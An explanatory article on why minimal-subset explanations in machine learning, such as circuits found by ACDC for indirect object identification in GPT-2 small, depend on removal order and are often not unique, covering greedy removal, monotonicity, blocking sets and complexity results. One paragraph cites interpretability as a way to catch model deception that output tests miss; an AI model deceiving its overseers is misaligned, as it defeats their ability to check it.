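# Order dependence and non-uniqueness of minimal subsets in machine learning explanations

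## What is a minimal-subset explanation, and how is one found?

A minimal-subset explanation identifies a small group of a machine learning system's parts that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. The parts may be words in an input, examples in the training data, numerical weights, or connections inside a neural network. Researchers usually find the group by switching parts off one at a time, leaving a part off if the behaviour persists without it. The group that remains can depend on the order in which they try the parts.

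The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The model has 144 attention heads, which are units that carry information from one word position to another. Working by hand, they identified 26 heads that perform the task. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

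Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with a program called ACDC. It searches over finer parts called edges, which connect the output of one unit to the input of a later one. At one tolerance setting, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges for the IOI task, a little over 1%. Researchers call such a subgraph a circuit. The total number of edges depends on how they are counted; *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives 32,491 for the same model, which is 432 fewer, or exactly three per attention head. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), IOI has since become the most-replicated task in circuit discovery.

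Much of this work is motivated by safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the hope that understanding a model's internals will help people detect and control behaviour that output tests can miss, such as deception. For that purpose, it is important to know whether the 443 edges are the only ones that could carry the behaviour or just one of many sets that could.

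### The common form

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the problem in a general form that applies to far more than circuits. The full set G has n components, each of which is a part that a researcher can remove. The faithfulness criterion Φ is a yes-or-no test of whether a subset still reproduces the behaviour closely enough. A subset S is sufficient if Φ(S) is true. The task is to find a small sufficient subset.

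Each ingredient involves a choice that affects what the answer means. Wang and colleagues removed only attention heads and kept all the MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers, so their 26 heads are enough only when the MLPs are also running. When they switched off every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

Most measures of faithfulness come in degrees, so applying the criterion also requires choosing a cut-off. Conmy and colleagues use the KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the full model assign the same probabilities to every next word and grows as those probabilities diverge. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measure how much the output changes when a prompt that does not call for the answer is replaced by one that does, then divide the circuit's change by the full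 model's. A perfect score is 1, and in one experiment they chose the circuit size at which the average distance from 1 fell below 0.2.

The same form covers explanations developed in separate fields. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 methods for explaining predictions all work by simulating the removal of input features. Most give each feature a score, but some return a subset. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that work on input features, training data and internal components shares its main techniques and differs mostly in what it perturbs. The table covers these three cases and weight pruning.

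| Components | What the researcher removes | What takes its place | What counts as "still works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | Words, pixels or table columns | A neutral value, an average over other possible values, or a separate model that never had the feature | The prediction stays the same, or nearly so |
| Training examples | Items in the training set | Nothing; the researcher trains the model again without them | The new model gives the same result on the test case |
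| Weights | Individual numbers inside the network | Zero | The thinned network, after retraining, is about as accurate as the original |
| Internal connections | Edges or whole units in a trained network | Zero, an average, or the value from another input | The output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's |

Two of the rows need a qualification. Work on training data usually looks for a set whose removal changes the result, which is the opposite of a sufficient set. In the leave-one-out method that Zhang and colleagues describe, the researcher deletes one example, retrains the model and records how much the result changes. The natural extension is to delete a whole group of examples.

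In lottery-ticket pruning, researchers delete most of a network's weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and train them again, whereas circuit discovery keeps the weights frozen. The pruned network can learn new ways of doing the task during retraining, so its success shows what the remaining weights can learn, which is weaker evidence about how the original network did the task.

### Switching a component off

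Deleting an attention head is harder than deleting a word from a sentence, because later layers still require an input where the head's output used to be. Ablation means switching a component off by replacing its output with a substitute, and there are several possible substitutes.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant, and zeroing it would then do more damage than removing the information alone. They prefer mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences keep the grammar of the IOI prompts but use three unrelated names, so the average still indicates that a name belongs in this position, but not which one.

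Interchange ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another specific input. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues use prompts with the same structure but three different names. For example, Alice and Bob go to the store, but Charlie hands over the milk, so the sentence has no single right ending. They prefer this method because using zeros or averages can put a network into states that no real input would produce.

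Whether a circuit is sufficient depends on how everything else is switched off. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on IOI with the same tolerance under two kinds of ablation. Interchange ablation left 353 edges on average and zero ablation left 2,195, and the larger circuits were slightly less accurate. But zero ablation did better when Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small networks compiled from known programs, where the right circuit is known in advance. It recovered both circuits perfectly, while interchange ablation did poorly.

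### Greedy removal

The most common search goes through the components once:

1. Put all n components in some sequence, the removal order, and start with every one of them switched on.
2. Switch off the next component in the sequence, with all those already discarded still off, and apply the faithfulness criterion.
3. If the criterion holds, discard the component for good. If it fails, switch the component back on and keep it.
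4. Move to the next component, without going back to earlier decisions.
5. After the last component, return whatever is still on.

This is greedy removal, and ACDC is a version of it that works backwards from the model's output. The procedure doesn't specify the removal order. Conmy and colleagues describe the order in which ACDC visits the edges entering a unit as a hyperparameter, a setting the user chooses.

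Greedy removal is appealing because it needs only about n tests for n components, whereas a full search would have to consider 2ⁿ subsets. With 20 components, that is about 20 tests instead of roughly a million. With 32,923 edges, the number of subsets has 9,911 digits.

Testing each edge even once can be slow. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) timed ACDC at over five hours for 200 IOI examples and over eleven hours for 400, on one high-end graphics processor. A 13-billion-parameter model in the same study has 3.88 million edges, too many for greedy removal to be practical.

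Faster methods therefore skip the sequence of tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once and keeps the highest-ranked ones. It took 21 seconds on the 200 examples. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues propose, attaches an adjustable switch to every edge, trains all the switches together and rounds each to on or off at the end. These methods have no removal order to vary, but each run still returns only one subset, so the reader still doesn't know whether other subsets would also work.

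### Minimal sets and smallest sets

A minimal set is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. A smallest set has the fewest components of any sufficient set. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set can be much larger than the smallest.

A toy network from Hadad and colleagues makes the difference concrete. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network combines their outputs by exclusive-or (written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

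- v₁ computes x₂
- v₂ and v₃ each compute x₁
- v₄ and v₅ each compute x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ computes x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The duplicates cancel, so the whole network outputs x₂. To qualify as an explanation, a subset must match this output on every input. The smallest subset that does is {v₁}. The pair {v₂, v₄} also matches it, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither v₂ nor v₄ does so alone, so the pair is also minimal, even though it is twice the size of {v₁}.

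Greedy removal does badly on this network. It can discard v₆, but removing any one of the other five changes the output, so it keeps all five, even though v₁ alone would have been enough. Whether a single pass ends at a minimal set depends on the criterion, and authors sometimes use "minimal" loosely to describe a greedy result.

In real networks the gap is hard to measure, because a thorough check requires searching an enormous number of subsets. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports such a check on 19 circuits from models that had undergone extra training to concentrate a behaviour in few edges. Eleven had no smaller faithful subset. Seven of the other eight had between one and three unnecessary edges. The comparable circuits in models without the extra training were all too big to check. The smallest had 68 edges, and the median was 416.

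There is indirect evidence that greedy methods can return subsets much larger than the smallest one on ordinary models. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit that was as faithful as ACDC's but had fewer than half as many edges.

### Measuring how far two sets agree

Most researchers compare two sets using the Jaccard overlap, also known as intersection-over-union, which is the number of components the sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e, f} share two components and contain six different ones in total, so their overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

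Jaccard overlap is a stricter measure than it may look. In the example, each set shares half its members with the other, yet the score is a third. The measure also penalises differences in size, so a circuit of 100 edges that lies wholly inside one of 400 scores only 0.25. Published figures may use other denominators. Bhaskar and colleagues compared two circuits in the 13-billion-parameter model, one of 1,041 edges and one of 1,464, and described the 653 shared edges as 62.7% of the smaller circuit. Their Jaccard overlap is 653/1,852, or 0.35.

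Whether an overlap counts as low depends on how much overlap would be expected by chance. Two random selections of 443 edges from 32,923 would share about six, an overlap below 0.01. An overlap of 0.35 between circuits that small is therefore far above chance, but most of the edges in the two circuits still appear in only one of them.

### Order dependence, non-uniqueness and noise

When two searches for the same behaviour return different sets, there are several possible reasons, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

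Order dependence means that the same procedure, on the same model and data, returns different sets when only the removal order changes. Suppose either of two components can do a job alone. Greedy removal discards whichever one it tests first and must then keep the other.

Non-uniqueness means that more than one minimal set exists for a given model and criterion, whether or not any procedure finds them. The exclusive-or network has five minimal sets: {v₁}, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Yet greedy removal returns the same five components whatever order it tries them in. Getting the same result in every order therefore does not prove that the explanation is unique. However, if two orders lead to different minimal sets, the explanation is not unique.

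Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found evidence of non-uniqueness that does not depend on removal order. They trained very small networks on exclusive-or and tested every candidate explanation of which logic gates the network implements and where. Several mutually incompatible explanations passed the tests.

Noise is variation from the random parts of an experiment, such as which prompts were sampled or how an optimiser started. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each. Circuits found with a better edge-scoring method overlapped at least as much as those found with the older method, and often more, so some of the disagreement had come from estimation error. Non-uniqueness would remain even with unlimited data, so better estimates cannot remove it.

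The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points and found circuits that were almost equal in size and faithfulness, but pairs typically overlapped by only 0.5 to 0.7. The random start explains why a particular run found the circuit it did, but so many different circuits doing about equally well suggests that the model also contains real alternatives.

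Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used almost entirely separate circuits for two groups of sentence templates in a grammar task. Rewording the prompts in this way changes the behaviour under study, so the resulting change of circuit is neither noise nor order dependence.

To isolate the effect of order, a test shuffles the removal order and keeps the model, prompts, ablation, criterion and tolerance fixed. Greedy removal is then deterministic for a given order, so any difference between the returned sets must come from the order.

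## Why does the removal order change the result, and when does it not?

A system with five components is enough to show how the removal order can change what greedy removal returns.

### A five-component example

In this example, the components are a, b, c, d and e. The behaviour holds if a is on and either b is on or both c and d are on. Component e has no effect. The minimal sets are {a, b} and {a, c, d}, and {a, b} is the smallest. The table shows greedy removal in two orders.

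| Step | Order e, d, c, b, a | Order a, b, c, d, e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without e, {a, b, c, d} works: discard e | Without a, {b, c, d, e} fails: keep a |
| 2 | Without d, {a, b, c} works: discard d | Without b, {a, c, d, e} works: discard b |
| 3 | Without c, {a, b} works: discard c | Without c, {a, d, e} fails: keep c |
| 4 | Without b, {a} fails: keep b | Without d, {a, c, e} fails: keep d |
| 5 | Without a, {b} fails: keep a | Without e, {a, c, d} works: discard e |
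| Result | {a, b} | {a, c, d} |

Only the relative order of b, c and d matters. If b comes up first, greedy removal discards it and must then keep both c and d. If c or d comes up first, greedy removal discards it and must then keep b. The other one is useless without its partner, so it is discarded too. Among the three, b comes first in a third of the 120 possible orders, so 40 orders return {a, c, d} and the other 80 return {a, b}.

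These frequencies are a poor guide to which route the system relies on. Greedy removal returns the route through c and d less often because that route has two parts, and removing either one breaks it. If the alternative to b had 99 parts instead of two, greedy removal would return it in only one order out of 100. A researcher who tried ten random orders would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

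Switching off one component at a time from the full system reveals even less. Removing a stops the behaviour. Removing b has no effect because c and d are still there, and removing c or d has no effect because b is still there. A method that scores each component by the effect of its own removal would give b, c and d a score of zero, the same as the idle component e, even though every sufficient set contains either b or both c and d.

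### What follows if extra components never hurt

The criterion in the example is easy to analyse because it is monotone, meaning that adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. "At least six components are on" is monotone, but "an odd number of components are on" is not. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (Marques-Silva and Janota, 2014) shows that many problems in Boolean logic can be reduced to finding a minimal set under a monotone criterion. One such problem is finding, within a contradictory collection of statements, a contradictory group that becomes consistent if any one of its statements is removed.

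Four facts hold for every monotone criterion that the full system satisfies.

1. One pass of greedy removal returns a minimal set. Hadad and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose the pass returned a set C with a smaller sufficient set C′ inside it. Pick a component x that is in C but not in C′. When the pass tested x, the rest of C was still on, so the set under test contained C′. A set that contains a sufficient set is sufficient, so the test succeeded and the pass discarded x. But then x could not be in C.

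2. Every minimal set is the result of some order. Take a minimal set M and test everything outside it first. All of M stays on during these tests, so each one succeeds and the pass discards the component. Only M is left. None of its members can go, because M contains no smaller sufficient set.

3. A component belongs to every minimal set exactly when it is indispensable. Suppose that removing x alone breaks the behaviour. Any set without x lies inside the full system minus x, so if that set were sufficient, the full system minus x would be sufficient too. Every sufficient set must therefore contain x. Now suppose instead that the behaviour survives the removal of x. A pass that tests x first will discard it and go on to return a minimal set without it.

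4. The minimal set is unique exactly when all its members are indispensable. If M is the only minimal set, each of its members belongs to every minimal set, so each is indispensable. In the other direction, if every member of M is indispensable, any minimal set N must contain all of M. Since M is already sufficient and N contains no smaller sufficient set, N and M are the same.

The first two facts imply that, under a monotone criterion, the sets reachable by some removal order are exactly the minimal sets. The result therefore depends on the order exactly when there is more than one minimal set.

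The fourth fact gives a quick test for uniqueness. After one pass has found a minimal set, the test switches everything back on and then switches off each member of the set by itself. In the example, {a, b} fails because the behaviour survives without b, so a second minimal set exists, and a pass that tests b first will find it. For a circuit of 443 edges out of 32,923, the check would take 443 tests, about 1.3% as many as the original pass. *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects* (Wang and Wang, 2017) proves the equivalent result for Markov boundaries, a statistical kind of minimal feature set.

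Retesting matters because the original pass tests most components after it has already removed others. In the order e, d, c, b, a, the pass keeps b only because it has already removed c and d.

### How many minimal sets there can be

No minimal set can contain another minimal set, so their number is limited. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that, among n components, a family of sets with this property can have at most as many members as there are ways to choose half of the components (rounding down if n is odd). The maximum is 924 for 12 components and 10,400,600 for 26, the number of attention heads in the hand-built IOI circuit.

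Greedy removal offers a neat way to prove this, which is Lubell's 1966 proof in different words. Take a minimal set with k members. There are k!(n − k)! orders that test everything outside it first, and all of them return that set. No order can return two different sets, so the groups of orders belonging to different minimal sets never overlap, and together they cannot exceed the n! orders that exist. Dividing by n! turns this into a limit on the minimal sets themselves:

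Σ 1 / C(n, k) ≤ 1

The sum runs over all minimal sets, where k is the size of each set and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k components from n. C(n, k) is largest when k is half of n, so every term is at least one divided by that largest value. The number of minimal sets therefore cannot exceed that value.

This limit is reached when the behaviour needs any six of 12 components, because all 924 sets of six are then minimal. In this case, the order changes which components greedy removal returns but never how many. In the five-component example, the order can also change the number, because a minimal set can have two or three members.

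Minimal sets all have the same size if they satisfy a condition from matroid theory, which generalises linear independence. For any two minimal sets M and N, and any component x in M but not in N, there must be a component y in N but not in M such that replacing x with y in M gives another minimal set. Each swap gives M one more component in common with N without changing its size. After enough swaps, every component of M is also in N. The two sets are then identical, because no minimal set strictly contains another, so the original M and N must have been the same size.

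The five-component example fails this condition. Replacing b in {a, b} with c or d gives {a, c} or {a, d}, and neither works. The condition holds when the task is to choose columns of a data table from which all the other columns can be computed exactly as weighted sums. There may be many minimal choices, but they all have the same number of columns.

### When there can be only one

The uniqueness test requires a search, but Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, identifies a case in which the answer is known in advance. A set of inputs to a fixed decision system is sufficient if knowing their values always determines the system's response. If the system has to handle every possible combination of input values, it has exactly one minimal sufficient set.

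The proof combines two cases into a third. Let I and J be sufficient sets of inputs, and let s and s′ be two cases that agree on the inputs I and J have in common. The third case, t, takes the inputs in I from s and all the others from s′. Since t agrees with s on I and with s′ on J, it gets the same response as both. So s and s′ get the same response, which means that the inputs shared by I and J are sufficient by themselves. Repeating this for all the sufficient sets leaves a single smallest one.

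The argument fails if t is a combination that never occurs. In Simas's example, a vehicle controller with two hazard sensors brakes when both read 0, steers when only the second reads 1, and continues when the first reads 1. If all four combinations can occur, the controller needs both sensors. If the sensors always agree, either one is enough to distinguish braking from continuing, so {1} and {2} are both minimal. This is why strongly correlated inputs are a common source of non-uniqueness.

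Requiring a set to work on every combination can also make it larger. Simas studied a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were needed to preserve them on all 4.3 billion combinations. Most of those combinations would not look like digits, so a researcher who wants a unique answer may have to explain behaviour that will never matter in practice.

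Uniqueness also depends on requiring exactly the same response. The proof uses the fact that if s matches t and t matches s′, then s matches s′, which can fail when matches are only approximate. Suppose a system outputs x₁ + x₂, where each input is 0 or 1, and an explanation only has to determine the output to within 1. Knowing either input is enough, but if neither is known, the output can vary by 2. So {x₁} and {x₂} are both minimal sets, even though all four input combinations occur. Most circuit criteria allow some tolerance, so testing them on every possible input would not guarantee a unique circuit.

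### When extra components can hurt

Without monotonicity, all four facts can fail. Suppose component z does a job by itself, y interferes with it, and x suppresses y. The full system works, and so do {x, z} and {z}, but {y, z} does not. Greedy removal in the order x, y, z keeps x, because removing it would let y interfere. It then discards y, keeps z, and returns {x, z}. The order y, x, z returns {z}.

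Here {z} is the only minimal set, but the result still depends on the removal order. The uniqueness test is also misleading, because removing x from the full system breaks the behaviour even though x is not in the minimal set. By contrast, the exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues has several minimal sets, but every removal order gives the same result, which is not minimal.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality to describe such cases. In their network, v₁ alone gives the right output, x₂, and v₆ is always 0. Of the 64 subsets of the network's six components, 16 output x₂. The table sorts those 16 by the highest grade each reaches.

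| Grade | What it requires of a sufficient set | Sets that reach this grade but no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | The 8 sufficient sets that contain v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃}, {v₁, v₄, v₅}, {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄}, {v₃, v₅} |
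| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient set has fewer components | {v₁} |

"Subset-minimal" means the same as "minimal", and "cardinally minimal" means the same as "smallest". Hadad and colleagues present {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as an example of a set that is only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal because removing any one of the five changes the output.

The grades matter because different search procedures guarantee different ones. Binary search uses the least compute. It puts the components in a sequence and switches off the first half. If the behaviour remains, it switches off the first three-quarters instead, and if not, only the first quarter. It continues until it finds a component where switching off everything before it preserves the behaviour, but switching off that component as well breaks it.

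In the five-component example, a binary search with the order e, d, c, b, a takes three tests and returns {a, b}. With the order a, b, c, d, e, it returns all five components because it can't remove a and so never removes the components after it. Both results are quasi-minimal, so quasi-minimality is a weak guarantee.

| Procedure | Tests needed for n components | Guarantee for any criterion | Guarantee for a monotone criterion |
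|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | Quasi-minimal | Quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | n | Reaches a quasi-minimal set at some point during the pass | Minimal |
| Greedy passes repeated until nothing changes | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Locally minimal | Minimal |
| Blocking-set search | Up to about 2ⁿ | None | Smallest |

For the 32,923 edges of GPT-2 small, a binary search would need about 16 tests, one pass would need 32,923, and repeated passes could need up to 542 million. Repeating the passes helps in the suppressor example, where a second pass would discard x and leave {z}. It doesn't help with the exclusive-or network, because shrinking the set of five components requires removing two at once.

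### Blocking sets

A blocking set shares at least one component with every sufficient set, so removing it leaves no sufficient set intact and prevents the behaviour. In the five-component example, the minimal blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and {b, d}. Removing a is enough by itself. If a stays, b and either c or d must be removed, because c and d together can replace b.

Under a monotone criterion, a set of components is blocking exactly when switching it off in the full system stops the behaviour. If the remaining components still contained a sufficient set, they would be sufficient too. An indispensable component is therefore a blocking set with one member.

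Sufficient sets and blocking sets determine each other. To work, a circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set. The minimal blocking sets here are {a}, {b, c} and {b, d}. Two minimal sets include a member of each, {a, b} and {a, c, d}, and these are the minimal sufficient sets. The smallest is {a, b}. Likewise, the minimal sets that include a member of both {a, b} and {a, c, d} are the three minimal blocking sets.

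Hadad and colleagues use this duality to search for a smallest set. Their algorithm looks for blocking sets with one member, then two, and so on. At each stage it computes the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set found so far, and checks whether that set is sufficient. In the five-component example it works as follows:

1. Switch off each component by itself. Only {a} is blocking.
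2. The smallest set that includes a member of {a} is {a}, but a alone is not sufficient.
3. Switch off each pair that does not contain a. Of the six pairs, {b, c} and {b, d} are blocking.
4. The smallest set that includes a member of all three blocking sets is {a, b}, which is sufficient.

The search takes 13 tests and proves that no smaller set exists. Stopping early is still useful, because the size found at each stage is a lower bound on the size of any sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues used blocking sets of up to three members on a digit classifier with 31 neurons, which meant checking at most 4,991 subsets. In some runs, the circuit from a single greedy pass matched the lower bound, so it was a smallest set. With 32,923 edges, there would be about six trillion subsets of three to check.

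### Monotonicity in real networks

Chen and colleagues found something close to blocking sets in GPT-2: three edges that form a path from the input, through the first MLP layer and one late attention head, to the output. Switching off any one edge left accuracy on the IOI task at 99.8% or higher, but switching off any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. Testing edges one at a time would therefore miss all three.

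The same experiments show that monotonicity can fail in a real language model, where adding components to a sufficient set made it insufficient. IOI sentences come in two templates, depending on whether the repeated name appears first or second in the opening clause. With all three edges off, the rest of the model scored 31.2% overall, so it must have scored 31.2% or less on at least one template. But when Chen and colleagues searched for circuits on each template separately and excluded the three edges, they found small circuits that performed well. So for at least one template, a small circuit without the edges works, but the whole model minus those edges, which contains that circuit, fails.

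Hadad and colleagues propose a stricter criterion designed to be monotone. A circuit passes only if its output stays within the tolerance for every input in a chosen range, whichever values the switched-off components are given from those they could take on inputs in a second range that includes the first. The criterion must also cover every combination of these values, including combinations in which different components take their values from different inputs.

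Suppose a researcher adds a component to a circuit that passes. The new component now takes its value on the current input. The smaller circuit already had to work with that value when the component was off, because the current input lies in both ranges. The larger circuit therefore also passes, since it only has to work in situations where the smaller one already does.

The proof assumes that each component inside the circuit keeps the value it would have in the full model. This holds when no switched-off component feeds into a switched-on one. Otherwise, the replacement values can change what the circuit's components compute, and the proof does not cover that case.

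Checking the criterion is also slow, because it requires software that proves a bound over a continuous range of inputs. For the 31-neuron digit classifier, a greedy pass that certified only the requirement on inputs took an average of 612 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a pass that tested a sample of inputs. The slower pass gave a much stronger result, since only 19.2% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance across the whole range.

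### How hard it is to find a smallest set

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that the difficulty lies partly in the problem itself, not only in current algorithms. They ask whether a multi-layer perceptron, a network made only of ordinary neurons in layers, contains a sufficient circuit of at most a given size.

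If the circuit only has to reproduce the network's output on one input, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but no known method can find one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is thought to be harder. Even checking a proposed circuit then involves searching all possible inputs for one where its output differs from the network's.

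Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within any fixed number of neurons, or any fixed percentage, of the smallest size. Counting the minimal circuits is also intractable, and finding a small blocking set is NP-hard.

These results describe the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. They find that a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input can be computed quickly, and they argue that ACDC is well suited to finding this kind of circuit. Such a circuit can still contain many components that do nothing.

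It is an open question in their framework whether a minimal circuit of any size can be found quickly for a single input. If the criterion is monotone, one greedy pass is enough. But their circuits replace missing neurons with zero (zero ablation), and adding a neuron can then make the circuit worse, so the criterion may not be monotone.

The search can be hard even when there is only one minimal set. In the case where Simas proves uniqueness, checking whether a single input can be removed is still coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete, when the system is given as a compact circuit. One counterexample is enough to show that the input matters, but showing that it never matters may require ruling out an enormous number of cases.

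### Redundancy, cancellation and near-equal sums

The simplest source of non-uniqueness is redundancy, where two components can do the same job. Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, give a toy model in which a task needs node A and either B₁ or B₂, so the minimal sets are {A, B₁} and {A, B₂}. B₁ normally inhibits B₂, but B₂ takes over if B₁ is off. GPT-2 small has backup heads that behave much like B₂, staying mostly inactive until the main heads that copy the name are off. The uniqueness test detects this kind of redundancy because the full system can still do the task without B₁.

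Another source is cancellation, where components have opposite effects. In a second toy model from Niels and Iván, node A performs the task by itself, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1. These two cancel out when both are on, but removing only one makes the output wrong. Every node therefore seems necessary, so greedy removal keeps all three in any order, although A alone would be enough.

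If a researcher treats the +1 and −1 nodes as a single component, greedy removal discards it and returns {A}. So the result can depend on how finely the researcher divides the network as well as on the removal order. In this model, cancellation only hides the smallest set, but in others it can also create new minimal sets, such as {v₂, v₄} in the exclusive-or network.

Alternatives can also arise when no component duplicates or cancels another, because there are so many ways to add up their contributions. Suppose an output is the sum of 20 terms, each between 0 and 1. There are 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million, and their sums all lie between 0 and 20. That range contains 2,000 intervals of width 0.01, so each contains about 520 subset sums on average. If a criterion ignores differences of less than 0.01, all the subsets in an interval are interchangeable.

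The subset sums are concentrated near the middle of their range. If the terms are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, an interval near the middle contains around 3,000 sums, while one near either end contains very few. When all the terms are positive, the full system's output is at the top of the range, where few other subsets have nearly the same sum. In a real network, some contributions are positive and others are negative, so the full output can lie well inside the range, where many subsets have nearly the same sum.

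A stricter criterion leaves fewer coincidences. If the explanation has to match two numbers instead of one, the million subsets are spread over four million cells, and 20 terms no longer guarantee that two subsets will coincide. But each additional term doubles the number of subsets, and a language model has thousands of edges. Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove, under mild assumptions, that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in a language model. Looking for backup components would not reveal these alternatives, because a component in one circuit need not have a counterpart in another.

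## Is there one right set of input features?

Researchers look for small sets of input features to explain a single prediction or to choose variables for a whole dataset. To explain a prediction, they find which pixels of an image, or which fields of a form, are enough to guarantee the model's answer. To choose variables, they find a few columns from which a model can predict well. Both problems can have many minimal sets, and the order in which features are removed can determine which one the researcher finds.

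### Guaranteeing one prediction

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, apply greedy removal to the features of one input. They start with every feature fixed at its actual value, then release the features one at a time, allowing each to take any value. After each release, a solver for logical and numerical constraints searches for values of the released features that would change the prediction. If it proves that none exist, the newly released feature stays released. If it finds some, that feature goes back to its actual value and becomes part of the explanation.

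This criterion is monotone because fixing an extra feature leaves fewer inputs to check, so it cannot break a guarantee that already holds. If the solver is exact, one pass therefore returns a minimal set.

Their simplest example is a model with two whole-number inputs. It outputs 2 if neither input is positive, and 1 otherwise. For the inputs 3 and 2, the output is 1. Fixing the first input at 3 guarantees this output whatever the second is, and fixing the second at 2 guarantees it whatever the first is. Each input is therefore a minimal explanation on its own, and greedy removal returns whichever one it tests last.

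Simas's uniqueness result does not apply here, even though every combination of the two inputs can occur. The result requires a set to determine the output in every case, and the only minimal set that does so here contains both inputs. An explanation of one prediction has to work only for cases that share the fixed values, and several small sets can meet this easier condition.

The order in which pixels are tested can visibly change the explanation of an image. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3, in images of 784 pixels. When they tested the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanations kept the lower part of the image and dropped the upper part. Pixels are easy to release early in the pass because most of the image is still fixed. By the end, so many have been released that the last pixels are needed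 to guarantee the prediction. A reader who did not know the order might conclude that the network uses only the bottom of a digit.

Ignatiev and colleagues remark that a different order could give better results. They show the explanations that result from testing pixels far from the centre first, or dark pixels first, and note that a single image can have "myriads of possible explanations".

They also searched for smallest explanations through blocking sets, much as Hadad and colleagues later did for circuits. Whenever a candidate explanation fails, the solver produces an input that gets a different prediction, and the features that changed in that input form a blocking set. On nine datasets with 9 to 22 features, the greedy explanations were on average 2% to 32% larger than the smallest ones. The search ran out of time on three other datasets and found no smallest explanation for any digit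 image within an hour.

### Choosing the order

One strategy is to test the least important features first, in the hope of releasing as many as possible. VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) does this by altering one pixel at a time, recording how much the network's confidence in its answer falls, and then testing the pixels from least to most sensitive. It also offers a more limited guarantee, which holds only if each released pixel stays within a set distance of its actual value.

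They compared the sensitivity order with 100 random orders on each of ten images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation. They also compared average sizes and times on larger samples of digits and traffic signs, letting pixels change by up to 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on MNIST with a different network and a limit of 1%. One of their orders used Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution across many combinations of features. Another took the pixels in sequence.

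| Images and permitted change | Order | Average pixels in the explanation | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5% | Sensitivity | 180.6 | 174.8 |
| Digits, 5% | Random | 294.2 | 157.5 |
| Traffic signs, 0.5% | Sensitivity | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| Traffic signs, 0.5% | Random | 383.5 | 814.2 |
| Digits, 1% | Sensitivity | 153.2 | 90.3 |
| Digits, 1% | Shapley values | 175.7 | 93.1 |
| Digits, 1% | In sequence | 231.5 | 98.1 |

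In the test by Bassan and colleagues, going through the pixels in sequence instead of in order of sensitivity made the explanations 51% larger but took only 9% longer.

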